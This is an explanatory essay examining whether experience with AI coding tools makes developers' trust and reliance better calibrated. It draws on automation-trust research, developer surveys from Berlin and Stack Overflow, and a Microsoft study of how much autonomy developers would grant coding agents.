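# Whether experience with AI tools makes developers' trust in them better calibrated

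## Trust, reliance and what it means for them to be calibrated

AI coding tools write and change software on a developer's instruction. The simpler ones suggest the next few lines as the developer types. A coding agent takes a task described in plain words, plans it, edits files and runs commands over several steps. Many agents show a permission prompt before a risky step, asking the developer to approve that one action. Developers decide how much to check. Some read every change before accepting it, some skim, and some turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time.

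Developers who have used AI tools for longer tend to delegate more work to them. Observers often attribute this to earned trust, meaning that developers saw the tools do well and adjusted. If so, long-time users should be better than newcomers at judging when to step in. But the same pattern would appear if long-time users had tired of checking, if the tools had improved for everyone, or if developers whom the tools served badly had stopped using them and were no longer counted. Most of the vocabulary for separating these explanations comes from older research on autopilots, ships and factory controls.

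### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions many later researchers borrow, describes trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A developer who trusts a tool expects it to do what the job needs without being sure that it will. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output, or letting the tool act, whatever one believes about it. Stated trust, which is what people report in a survey or an interview, is evidence only of the attitude.

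Lee and See link trust to reliance through a sequence they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the tool shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act (reliance) if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on the machine. People can rely on advice without trusting its source, too. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway, having decided that it is still the best option.

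The gap between what people report and how much they rely on automation varies by setting. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US military aviators completed four trials of a simulated multitasking exercise in which they could use automation for four subtasks. The kind of subtask and the workload predicted how much they used the automation, but their general inclination to trust technology and their trust ratings after each trial did not. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their ratings accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation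 in agreement. Questionnaires therefore give some information about behaviour, but far too little to replace observing it.

Researchers on automation still use Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) terms for the two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. For a single decision, the matching terms are over-reliance, which means using output that one should have rejected, and under-reliance, which means rejecting output that one should have used. Reliance is warranted when it gives a better result than going without the tool.

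How much people trust a machine does not settle whether they misuse it or how well they watch it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures under one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent.

### Behaviours that stand in for trust

Usage logs hold no attitudes, so researchers who work from them take some observable act as a sign of trust. Such an act is a behavioural proxy. In software, five of them recur:

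- how long or how often a developer has used a tool;
- accepting the code it suggests;
- approving the actions it asks to take;
- granting it autonomy, meaning how far it may decide and act before a person must agree;
- delegation, and in particular which tasks the developer chooses to hand over.

All five behaviors have causes besides trust. Developers may keep using a tool because their employer pays for it and expects them to use it. They may accept a suggestion intending to rewrite half of it. They may approve an action out of habit, paying less attention to the request because they have seen many like it. Developers approve the great majority of their agents' requests, but this is as consistent with fatigue as with confidence. Auto-approve makes sense in a throwaway project where a mistake does no harm. And people may delegate a task because it bores them.

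The aviation researchers' indicators are sensible definitions of behaviour, but a further difficulty is that they deliberately leave out whether the behaviour was right. Ranes and colleagues count an operator as relying on the automation if they don't try to override it, even when it makes mistakes, and as intervening if they take manual control, even when the automation is accurate.

### Why a rate of use cannot measure calibration

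Calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance follows the tool's actual reliability from case to case. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the overall match between trust and capability, and add two other terms. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust differs between more and less capable automation, and specificity is whether that trust applies to a particular function at a particular moment or to the system as a whole. A developer reviewing code needs all three, because each decision concerns one change.

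Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, each receive 100 changes from the same tool, 10 of them faulty, and each accepts 90.

| | Good changes accepted (of 90) | Faulty changes accepted (of 10) | All changes accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90 (90%) |
| Ben | 81 (90%) | 9 (90%) | 90 (90%) |

Suppose an AI tool's work is good 90 percent of the time, and two developers, Ana and Ben, each accept 90 percent of it. They would look the same in a log that records only acceptances. But Ana rejects all the faulty work, while Ben accepts faulty work as often as good work, so on average he does no better than if he accepted 90 percent of it at random. Ben is well calibrated in Lee and See's narrow sense because his acceptance rate matches the tool's reliability, but his trust has no resolution because it doesn't vary with the quality of the work.

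The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of the tool's output that is correct, *g* the acceptance rate for correct output and *f* the acceptance rate for faulty output. The overall acceptance rate *a* is then

*a* = *p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With *a* and *p* both at 0.9, the equation still has two unknowns, and *f* can take any value from 0 to 1 while *g* varies only between 1 and about 0.89. A third developer could accept all ten faulty changes and 80 of the 90 good ones and still have an acceptance rate of 90 percent.

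Trends over time have the same problem, and it matters more for the question of experience. If Ana accepts every good change and no faulty ones, and the tool improves from 70 to 90 percent correct, Ana's acceptance rate rises from 70 to 90 percent even though Ana's judgement hasn't changed. Another developer might start out just as careful, with a tool that stays at 70 percent correct, but begin to accept two in every three faulty changes. That developer's acceptance rate also rises from 70 to 90 percent, so both developers appear from the log to have grown more trusting.

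Researchers can measure calibration by comparing how often a developer accepts correct output with how often they accept faulty output. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the better the developer tells correct output from faulty output. A low acceptance rate for correct output means under-reliance, and a high rate for faulty output means over-reliance. Computing either rate requires knowing which outputs were faulty, which ordinary usage records don't include.

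Researchers who study AI advice have reached the same view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that neither how often people agree with the AI nor how often they switch to its answer shows whether their reliance was appropriate. Ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show this either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also distinguishes measuring how people rely on AI from the harder task of showing that they rely on it when they should.

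Even a score that takes correctness into account can mislead if it combines how often people follow right advice with how often they override wrong advice. When most advice is right, a general drift towards following it is enough to raise the combined score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. These results give no reason to think that people had learned to tell good advice from bad.

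One qualification applies to the whole scheme. Ana's record is possible only if something about the faulty changes gives them away. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all errors were random, the best policy on performance alone would be a blanket one: always follow the AI if it does better on average than the person, and never if it does worse. Ben would then be losing out by rejecting anything, since those ten rejections discard nine good changes to stop one bad one. (Whether that is a poor bargain depends on the bad one. A change that wipes a customer database can outweigh nine small conveniences.)

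### Judgements before and after advice

Acceptance rates have a blind spot. A person who accepts correct output may have recognised its quality, or may have held the same answer already, in which case the tool merely agreed with them. Schemmer and colleagues get round this by having people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They set aside the cases in which the first decision and the advice coincide, because nobody can tell there whom the person relied on. The remaining cases give two ratios:

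- **Relative AI reliance**: of all cases in which the person was at first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance**: of all cases in which the person was at first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and a person who could perfectly tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice would score 1 on both. A score below 1 indicates under-reliance on the first measure and over-reliance on the second.

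Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. In the group that saw the AI's advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.87 percent. People mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.50 to 53.94 percent. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's judgment. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.87 percent, and their relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69.45 percent. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so trust scores alone would not have revealed the difference in reliance. Schemmer and colleagues also propose a demanding test,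 under which reliance is appropriate only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

Developers seldom write their own version of a change before looking at the tool's, so for code, researchers can usually recover at most the two acceptance rates. A larger gap in this literature is that the best measures of calibration come mostly from people with little experience of the work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers have rarely followed how reliance develops over time.

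### What experience could teach, and when

Developers can have two kinds of experience. Tool experience is how long or how often someone has used AI tools, or one tool in particular. Professional experience is years of practice in the work itself. A programmer with twenty years of practice may be new to coding agents, while a recent graduate may never have worked without one. Comparisons often blur the two kinds of experience. Lee and See report a finding that pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. Pilots are used to automation but are also professionals, so the comparison does not show which kind of experience made the difference, or whether the pilots were right to trust and rely on automation more.

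Professional knowledge and tool experience could plausibly improve calibration in different ways. Professional knowledge gives people a basis for checking the output. *The Role of Learning in Appropriate Reliance* (2023) supports this with evidence that learning the task helped people judge when to rely on themselves and, once they had learned enough, when to rely on the AI. Tool experience could teach people where a particular tool tends to fail, but it could also lead them to trust the tool on faith. Lee and See describe a field study of operators adapting to new technology, in which trust rested first on trial and error, then on an understanding of how the technology worked, and finally on faith.

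*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the best general account of when practice produces sound judgement. Daniel Kahneman had long studied flawed intuition and Gary Klein the impressive intuitions of fire commanders. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but they agreed that sound intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues predict outcomes, and people must be able to learn those cues through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses who sense an infection in a newborn before the blood test confirms it work under these conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters lack them, and gain confidence over the years without becoming accurate. Because people cannot tell whether an intuition is sound by how it feels, Kahneman and Klein advise judging it by the environment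 and the person's history of learning in it, and giving little weight to how sure the person is.

Coding with AI meets these conditions only in part. A program that fails to compile gives unmistakable feedback within seconds, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months and then be left for someone else to deal with. Kahneman and Klein call the likely result fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some parts of a job but not in others. They give the example of auditors who are good with accounts receivable but much less good at spotting fraud. Similarly, a developer might learn quite precisely when a tool's small bug fixes are reliable, and carry that confidence over to its handling of passwords, about which they have learned almost nothing.

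The feedback developers get also depends on what they do with the tool's changes. A developer who stops reading accepted changes sees only the faults that surface by themselves, and one who rejects a change never finds out whether it would have worked. Developers who check less therefore learn less about whether they need to check. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. They retell the story of a physician who predicted typhoid in patients, felt their tongues to make sure, and infected them with unwashed hands, which made the predictions come true. Unread code is a milder case, but developers can still mistake an absence of visible faults for working code.

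Replacing a tool every few months weakens both conditions. Cues that predicted the old version's mistakes may not predict the new one's, so the environment is less regular, and nobody gets prolonged practice with any one version. Slow feedback may arrive after the version it concerns has been replaced. Kahneman and Klein mention an earlier review of professions by James Shanteau, who found that expertise develops more readily when the thing being judged is stable. Developers can still learn, because simple, valid cues can take little practice (a child does not need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats), some weaknesses probably persist from version to version, and knowledge of programming remains useful across releases. On this account, experience should help most with faults that show up at once and recur across versions, and least with rare or delayed ones.

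Whether it does help is an empirical matter, and the evidence ranges from opinion surveys to hospital studies. Four questions make such different cases comparable:

1. What kind of experience did the researchers measure: time with the tool, or years in the profession?
2. What behaviour, or what survey answer, did they take as trust?
3. By what standard, if any, did they decide that the reliance was warranted?
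4. As experience grew, did people's reliance come to follow the tool's performance more closely, or did it merely grow?

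## Surveys that read trust from use and willingness to delegate

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports an exploratory survey of 242 people, conducted in August and September 2026, mainly about how developers divide work between themselves and coding agents. The survey also produced one score for use and another for trust, and people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. This appears to support the idea that AI tools earn developers' trust through use, but how well it does so depends on what went into the two scores.

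### Two scores, item by item

Ververs and colleagues at Freie Universität Berlin recruited respondents through their own contacts and 21 LinkedIn groups on AI and software engineering. Of the 413 people who answered at least one question, they dropped 132 who had answered fewer than 10 of the 19 central questions, 33 who gave the same answer to all of those questions, and 6 who failed an attention check. They count 171 of the remaining 242 as users, meaning people who run a coding agent at least monthly and named an agent tool they work with. Another 69 are non-users, though most of them use AI in some form, since only 18 people in the whole sample use no AI tools.

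The usage index combines two answers. One is how long the person has used AI tools of any kind for software development, in six steps from not at all to more than two years. The other is how often the person uses coding agents, in seven steps from never to several sessions a day. Ververs and colleagues spread each answer evenly between 0 and 1 and count frequency twice. With *L* for length of use and *I* for intensity:

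usage index = (*L* + 2*I*) / 3

Because the index gives double weight to how often developers use agents, a newcomer can score as more experienced than someone who has used AI tools for years. A developer who has used AI tools for more than two years but runs an agent only once a month scores (1 + 2 × 0.33) / 3, or about 0.56. A developer who started four months ago and runs agents several times a day scores (0.4 + 2 × 1) / 3, or 0.80. Ververs and colleagues call the index a rough approximation, and it mostly reflects how often people use agents now.

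The trust index averages agreement with four statements, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

- AI tools make the respondent more productive in development work.
- AI coding tools are over-hyped relative to what they deliver (scored in reverse, so that disagreeing counts as trust).
- "The more experience I gain with AI tools", the statement begins, "the more of my work I am willing to let them do".
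- For many tasks, the respondent trusts the AI tools more than themselves.

Only the last of these mentions trust. In the sequence Lee and See describe, the statements about productivity and hype are beliefs about the tool, the statement about trusting it over oneself is an attitude, and the statement about handing over work is close to an intention.

Averaging the four answers is still statistically defensible. Among the 223 people who answered all four questions, Cronbach's alpha was 0.82. Alpha measures how closely answers rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1, so 0.82 is comfortably high. But general enthusiasm for AI would make people agree with all four statements just as consistently, so a high alpha can't establish that the answers measure trust.

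### What heavier users say

The correlation between the usage index and the trust index was 0.58, so differences in use account for about a third (0.58²) of the variance in trust scores. Ververs and colleagues say the trend is not particularly strong at the level of individuals. It looks far clearer when they plot a separate smoothed curve for each attitude, but smoothing removes the variation between people that makes the individual trend weak.

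The users were enthusiastic but had reservations. Ninety-one percent agreed that AI tools make them more productive, 69 percent were willing to take moderate risks with a tool for a high payoff, and 68 percent said they let the tools do more as they gain experience. Only 36 percent agreed that they trust their tools more than themselves for many tasks, while 47 percent disagreed. Thirty percent thought AI coding tools were over-hyped, and 58 percent worried about becoming too reliant on them.

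Two further questions asked what people were comfortable delegating. The first concerned the kind of work they would hand over completely. Its options ran from none, through mechanical edits such as renaming, then small features and simple bug fixes, then large features and tricky bugs, up to judgement work such as making a major design decision. The second concerned how open the task could be, if it was serious but not highly critical. Here the options ran from small, precisely defined jobs in which the developer keeps every decision to open-ended ones in which the agent works from a minimal description. Non-users mostly stayed near the bottom of both scales. Nearly all heavy users would delegate substantial coding, and they would leave many more of the decisions to the agent as well. (A separate survey of 203 developers asked directly how much autonomy they would grant.)

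Ververs and colleagues rightly call these outcomes unremarkable, because someone who runs an agent several times a day has presumably become comfortable giving it work.

The answers about particular tasks are more informative. Respondents said who should do each of 19 activities, on a scale from the human alone to the agent alone. The table shows the share of each group who chose "mainly" or "alone" for either the human or the agent; the rest chose an equal split.

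| Activity | Mostly or only the agent: users | Mostly or only the agent: non-users | Mostly or only the human: users | Mostly or only the human: non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building throwaway prototypes | 84% | 38% | 4% | 41% |
| Mechanical clean-up and build fixes | 78% | 40% | 8% | 46% |
| Writing a change and checking it with tests | 66% | 21% | 15% | 59% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 18% | 36% | 51% |
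| Final judgement that a change can ship | 6% | 3% | 86% | 96% |

Compared with non-users, users would delegate far more low-stakes work to an agent, but hardly any more of the decision to ship. On the five-point scale, users' average answers for prototypes and for the shipping decision differ by 2.46 points, compared with 1.62 for non-users. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if experience had taught people where an agent is safe to use.

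The order of the tasks is nearly the same in both groups, which complicates that reading. People who seldom or never use agents are also most willing to delegate prototypes and least willing to delegate the decision to ship. Most programmers probably know without any practice with agents that a failed release does more harm than a failed prototype. In two questions about working style, both groups also preferred to work more closely with the agent when its mistakes were harder to spot, and their answers shifted by fairly similar amounts. For a familiar task whose result is easy to check, 34 percent of users and 31 percent of non-users would rather work closely with the agent than hand the task over. For an unfamiliar task with mistakes that would not be obvious, the figures were 78 and 67 percent.

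These answers also concern kinds of task, so they cannot show how well a developer judges particular changes.

### How much of the link is built in

The trust index is a plain average of the scores on four statements, so its covariance with use, from which the 0.58 correlation is computed, is the average of the four statements' covariances with use. Ververs and colleagues concede that agreement with two of the statements, those on productivity and on handing over more work, rises with use "almost by definition". Few people run an agent every day while believing that it slows them down, and anybody who runs one that often is already letting it do more of their work. Two of the four covariances would therefore be positive even if trust in any deeper sense had nothing to do with use.

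Trust and use would still be related without those two statements. Heavier users were also less likely to call the tools over-hyped and more likely to trust them over themselves, and neither is true of heavier users by definition. But with the two statements included, 0.58 is a poor guide to how strongly trust and use are related.

The statement on handing over more work asks people to summarise their own history, and 68 percent of users report that their willingness grew. This is the closest the survey comes to evidence of change within a person, and there is no reason to think that most of them are wrong about it. But they can't easily report the cause. Most users had lived through a large improvement in the tools, which Ververs and colleagues date to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Like Ana's acceptance rate, a developer's delegation could rise because the tools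 improved, even if their judgement stayed the same.

Before their survey, Ververs and colleagues analysed the writings of four well-known engineers who adopted coding agents early. One of them, Peter Steinberger, wrote that the real breakthrough had been OpenAI's GPT-5, and that some weeks after its release "I started trusting the model more and more". His trust grew through use, and because the model was better. By the end of 2025 he no longer read most of the code. Another of the four, Armin Ronacher, had also worked with agents for months and still reviewed every line. Both habits may have been reasonable, since Steinberger was mostly running many projects alone and Ronacher was building production infrastructure. Nobody could have predicted which habit each would have from the amount of experience he had with the tools.

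### People who distrust the tools stop using them

The survey questioned each developer only once, so a link between use and trust could arise because use builds trust, because trust leads to use, or because people who dislike the tools stop using them. If doubters tried agents and then quit, a later survey would find high trust among heavy users and low trust among everyone else, even if no developer had ever changed their opinion of agents.

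The usage index makes this harder to detect. A developer might have used AI tools for over two years, run agents daily for one of those years, and stopped after bad experiences. Asked how often they typically use agents now, they would answer "never" and score (1 + 0) / 3, or 0.33. That score places them among the inexperienced, although they may know more about how agents fail than many current users.

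How many such people were in the sample is unknown, but the pattern of use is consistent with there being some. Of 241 respondents, 56 had never used an agent or had tried one only once or twice, 164 used agents several times a week or more, and 21 fell in between. The correlation therefore largely reflects the difference between frequent users and people with almost no experience. Recruiting through LinkedIn groups about AI may have sharpened this contrast, since those groups attract people interested in the subject. Ververs and colleagues compared German respondents, who made up 63 percent of those who gave a country, with all the others and found similar views on who should do what. This eases concern about geography but not about enthusiasm, which the recruitment could have raised in both groups. Records that follow the same people over time, such as usage logs, can better distinguish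 learning from sorting.

Use can also grow without trust. One respondent wrote that judging the agent's code soon becomes boring, until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". That developer relies on the agent more than they think wise. They may score like any other heavy user on the usage index, and none of the four trust statements is about checking the agent's code.

### The worry that did not fade

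The survey doesn't measure whether the trust is deserved. Ververs and colleagues did not examine the code that respondents accepted or count its faults, and the 91 percent figure for productivity is the users' own opinion. The survey's measures of experience (mostly current use) and trust (mostly attitudes) moved together, but without a standard for warranted reliance, it can't test calibration.

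Concern about becoming too reliant on AI tools was about as common among light users as among heavy ones. This doesn't show whether practice had justified people's reliance or made them complacent, since concern would be expected to fade in both cases. It is also unclear what people were worried about. Some of the written comments describe a fear of losing skills or becoming dependent, which a developer can feel even about a tool that never makes a mistake. Ververs and colleagues suspect that the answers reflect differing views of where the profession is heading, and leave the question to later research.

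They interpret the trends as showing that people become less afraid of making full use of the tools, find more reasons for the enthusiasm about them, and learn to trust and rely on them. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible, and they warn against drawing precise conclusions because the sample represents no defined population. Some of the evidence supports their interpretation. Most users report that their willingness grew with experience, users still decide for themselves whether to ship, and 90 percent of them hold that a developer is as accountable for an agent's faulty code as for their own. People who had become carelessly dependent might well have answered differently, at least about shipping. The interpretation is therefore plausible for a good many of these developers, but the word "learn" goes further than the data, because it implies that the new belief is closer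 to the truth than the old one.

### More use, less stated trust

Trust in AI tools fell in 2025 as the tools spread, which suggests that use does not reliably produce trust. The *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 84 percent of respondents were using AI tools or planning to, up from 76 percent the year before. Of those asked about the accuracy of the output, 46 percent distrusted it and 33 percent trusted it, including only 3 percent who trusted it highly. The share with a favourable view of using AI tools fell to 60 percent, from more than 70 percent in 2023 and 2024.

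Stack Overflow's later article *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* says that the more developers used AI, the less they trusted it, with trust falling from 40 to 29 percent. (The survey's own results page gives 33 percent for 2025, and the article does not explain the difference.) The claim is true at most of the yearly totals, which do not show whether individuals who used AI more came to trust it less.

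Individuals may show the opposite pattern, with heavier users trusting AI more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller poll in which 47 percent of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38 percent of daily users. Heavier users were less distrustful, as in Berlin. Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose that in one year 40 of 100 developers are heavy users, and that 60 percent of them trust AI, compared with 30 percent of the other 60. Overall trust is 42 percent. A year later there are 60 heavy users, but trust has dropped to 45 percent among them and to 15 percent among the rest, so overall trust is 33 percent. Use has gone up and overall trust has gone down, although heavy users were the more trusting group in both years.

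Falling trust could even be a sign of better calibration. In the 2025 survey, 66 percent of respondents complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45 percent said that debugging AI-generated code takes longer. Developers who had expected too much and then met several of these near misses would be correcting a mistake by trusting less. But they might also have overreacted to a few failures. An opinion survey can't show whether their trust became better calibrated, and the same is true of the rising trust in Berlin. The article on tools offers another explanation, comparing AI to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape and weight, so that the cook has to relearn it each time.

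Stack Overflow also breaks the 2025 answers down by professional experience, though not by tool experience.

| Group | Use AI tools daily | Trust the output | Distrust the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 39.5% | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| 1–5 years of work | 55.5% | 34.1% | 43.2% |
| 5–10 years | 52.8% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| More than 10 years | 47.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |

Learners trust the output most but use the tools least, so more use does not mean more stated trust across these groups either. Trust declines with each step in seniority, but only by six points in total, and nearly a third of the most experienced developers still trust the output. Whether their extra caution is justified depends on how often the output they see is wrong. They may be giving AI harder problems, on which it performs worse, so their lower trust could be as accurate as the juniors' higher trust.

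Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to the software training firm Ardan Labs, in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), 83 percent of respondents use at least one AI tool in their work and 62 percent view doing so favourably, but just 6.6 percent trust AI output for many tasks, including important work decisions. The difference between this figure and the 33 percent of 2025 does not show that trust collapsed, because relying on a tool for important decisions demands much more trust than somewhat trusting its accuracy. The figures do show that developers can like AI tools and use them at work without trusting them with important decisions.

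Differences in who answered may explain some of the contrast with Berlin. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that respondents chose to take part. They may lean towards developers who still like to get answers from other people, whereas the Berlin sample may lean towards those interested in agents. The 2025 Stack Overflow survey also came before the November 2025 models, and the Berlin survey came after them.

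### Wariness from knowing production

Surveys seldom reveal why experienced developers hold back. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, proposes a reason in *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?* (2026). She was surprised that excellent developers, who are usually the first to take up new methods, were reluctant to commit fully to coding agents. Some of them love writing code or fear for their jobs, but Laycock thinks the main reason is that they know from experience how much more than building software it takes to keep it working in production, where customers depend on it and other teams have to change it for years. They readily use coding assistants but resist letting agents do all of the work, because nearly every system now in production was made by hand and nobody has yet had long experience with systems built by agents.

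Laycock's example is a week in which a Thoughtworks team built an airline application without writing any code themselves. The team spent about two thirds of its time working out the design at a whiteboard and the other third on the tests, instructions and checks that guided the agents. The application ran, but the build, the automated process that assembles and tests the software, was often red, meaning something had failed. Laycock worries that people will stop looking at a warning that is nearly always on, miss the next real failure, and then no longer be reassured by a green build either.

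A build that nearly always fails also doesn't give the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein say learning requires. Laycock's argument explains how professional experience could give developers good reasons to rely less on AI tools. Someone who has been called out at night to repair a failed system knows about faults that take months to appear, unlike a newcomer who has had a year of successful demonstrations.

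The evidence for this argument is limited to conversations and one deliberately extreme experiment. The argument also assumes that the hesitant developers are the good ones, but their caution could be under-reliance. Many experienced engineers are also enthusiastic. About half of the Berlin respondents held senior roles, and 41 percent of the sample ran agents several times a day.

Yet the wary developers Laycock describes and the heavy users in Berlin disagree less than they seem to. Laycock's colleagues are happy to have an assistant write code but not to trust it with production, and 86 percent of the Berlin users want a human to make the final judgement that a change is ready to ship. It is less clear what that judgement is based on when the person making it has read only part of the code.

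## Which tasks developers would hand over, and which they do

Developers in the Berlin survey said who should do each kind of task, but not why they wanted to keep some for themselves. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) looked for reasons in written answers from 448 professional developers at Microsoft. These developers were more reluctant to give up control of tasks that they identified with or felt answerable for. Neither reason is a judgement about how well the tool would do the task, so refusing to delegate is weak evidence of distrust.

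### Five levels of autonomy

Automation researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the scale in 1995. Its levels differ in who decides and who acts.

| Level | The developer | The AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | decides and acts | has no role |
| 2. Decision support | decides and acts | makes suggestions |
| 3. Consensual | must approve the work before it takes effect | produces the work |
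| 4. Monitored | may veto | decides and acts |
| 5. Full automation | has little or no part | decides and acts |

Choudhuri and colleagues focus on two boundaries in this scale. At the action boundary, between levels 2 and 3, the tool goes from giving advice to producing the work. At the decision-making boundary, between levels 3 and 4, the developer's approval becomes optional. A coding agent that shows a permission prompt before every change works at level 3. On auto-approve, the same agent works at level 4 if the developer is watching and can stop it, and at level 5 if nobody is watching.

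The researchers assigned the levels based on developers' written comments. Each developer chose two or three areas of their work and wrote, for each, where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers split these comments into 1,535 responses about single tasks and gave each response the highest level the developer would tolerate. They went through a fixed list of rules, ordered from least to most autonomy, and applied the first one that fitted. If the developer refused AI outright, the response was level 1; if they wanted only suggestions, level 2; if they insisted on approving the result, level 3; and so on. About 8 percent of the responses fell between two levels.

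Three language models from different companies applied the rules separately, and each answer received the majority label. Two of the researchers recoded the answers of 67 participants by hand and agreed closely with the models (weighted kappas of 0.95 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that different readers can apply the rules in the same way, but not that the levels match what developers would do, because people describing their hopes for AI may not think to mention that they would check the result. For example, one developer placed at level 5 wanted tests that even a manager could specify "and AI handles it", which leaves open whether anyone would read the tests.

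The answers are also older than the paper. Its numbers of invitations (8,000), replies (1,193) and exclusions match those in *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) for a survey sent out in July 2025, so the developers almost certainly answered before the improved models of November 2025.

For 74 percent of the task responses, the ceiling was level 3 or lower, meaning the developer wanted at least to approve the work. The ceiling was level 4 for another 10 percent and level 5 for 16 percent. The median ceiling was level 3 for development, testing and operations. It was level 2 for design and planning, and for a mixed group that included mentoring, learning and talking to clients.

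### What went with more autonomy

Developers had also rated their tasks on accountability (how responsible they felt for the outcome), identity (how far they identified with the task and enjoyed it for its own sake), demands (the mental effort it took) and importance. Choudhuri and colleagues estimated how these ratings, and some traits of the developer, related to the odds of letting AI cross each boundary, meaning the chance that a developer would allow it divided by the chance that they would not. Importance had no detectable relationship with these odds. An odds ratio below 1 means that developers who scored higher were less willing to let AI cross. The table gives the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor, with its 95 percent confidence interval.

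| Predictor | Action boundary | Decision-making boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identity | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Demands | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |
| Experience with AI tools | 1.27 (1.00–1.61) | 1.29 (1.01–1.65) |
| Tolerance for risk | 1.40 (1.00–1.96) | 1.46 (1.03–2.07) |
| Experience in software | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |

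These effects are modest. Overall, 26 percent of responses went past the decision-making boundary. As a rough guide, an odds ratio of 1.29 would raise that share to about 31 percent, and one of 0.78 would lower it to about 21.5 percent.

Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability matters at the first boundary, and identity and demands at the second. The contrast between boundaries is fairly clear for demands but weaker for accountability and identity, because their estimates at each boundary lie inside the confidence interval for the other. Statistical significance can be a poor guide to such differences. For experience with AI tools, the estimates of 1.29 and 1.27 are nearly equal, but only one is significant. A safer conclusion is that accountability and identity were both associated with keeping control, though the data don't show precisely where. When the researchers modelled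 all five levels together, identity was the only one of the four task ratings with a detectable effect.

Developers were more willing to give up the final say over work that demanded more effort, which makes it harder to treat delegation as a sign of trust. One developer loved coding but had "simply too much work to do" to want to keep doing it personally. That developer would hand over more in a busy month than in a quiet one, even if their opinion of the tool stayed the same.

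Developers with more experience of AI tools accepted more autonomy from them, while years in software had no detectable effect either way. Tolerance for risk, which developers may well have had before they ever used AI, had an effect at least as large as that of AI experience. The results can't show whether experience works through earned trust, the usual explanation, because the researchers deliberately left trust out of the model. They regard trust as bearing on whether AI can do a task, and they wanted to know whether developers think AI should do it. The results also can't show whether the experienced developers were right to accept more autonomy, since nobody checked the quality of any AI output.

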